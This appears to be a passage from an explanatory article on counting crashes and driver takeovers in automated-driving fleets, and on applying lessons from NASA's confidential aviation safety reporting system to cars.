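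Ignoring takeovers creates the opposite incentive. In 10 of the fleet's crashes, nobody took over. If the system were programmed to switch itself off two seconds before each of those impacts, the number of crashes with the system on at impact would fall from 10 to zero, but the five-second and 30-second counts would not change. Switching off six seconds before impact would also lower the five-second count, from 19 to 9, if the drivers still failed to react. But with six seconds' warning some would react, and a rule should not discourage a handover that prevents a crash. Reporting the delay from handover to harm, along with how many handovers ended safely, would let readers tell useful warnings from late ones.

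Aviation has dealt with a similar problem for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot suspend licences, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

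Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details from each report, add it to a public database and send alerts about urgent hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The system has received about two million reports.

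These reports cannot provide failure rates, and NASA warns users not to infer from them how common a problem is. Suppose the fleet's drivers voluntarily describe 20 of their 78 prevented crashes one year and 40 the next. The software may have become more dangerous, or a colleague's story may have persuaded more drivers to report. Because nobody records how many cases go unreported or why, the reports have the same informative selection problem as the takeovers.

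To measure rates, many airlines automatically check recordings of routine flights for events such as a steep approach or a late change of course, whether or not the crew reported anything. The FAA restricts how this data can be used to punish crews. A fleet could likewise use a random sample of its logs to estimate how many crashes drivers prevented, and confidential reports to learn what the drivers saw.

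The arrangement would need some changes for cars. A professional test driver may fear her employer more than the regulator, so the employer should not see who filed a report. A private owner does not risk losing a licence by taking over from driver assistance, but may worry that an insurer or a court will read the report. Companies also have reason to be cautious, because NHTSA can order a recall based on what they disclose. If regulators want candid reports of takeovers that ended well, the experience of 1975 suggests that the reports should go to a body that cannot punish anyone.
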